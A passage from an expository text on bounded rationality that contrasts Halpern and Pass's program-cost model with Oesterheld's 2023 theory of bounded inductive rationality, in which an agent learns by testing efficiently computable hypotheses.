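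The fourth position still contains an idealisation. Halpern and Pass count running a program against a player's payoff, but not working out which program is best. They assume that the players already know this from experience or analysis. If there are finitely many programs and inputs, and every program always stops, the owner of Yitz's laptop could work out which one is best. With no limit on the programs, there may be no best one, as in the halting quiz.

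*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) instead describes an agent that learns from experience. The agent faces a sequence of decisions, which may include bets on distant digits of π or games against players who predict its choices. To count as rational, it must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. An agent can make any finite number of bad decisions and still meet the first requirement, so that requirement offers little guidance to a player with only a few decisions to make.
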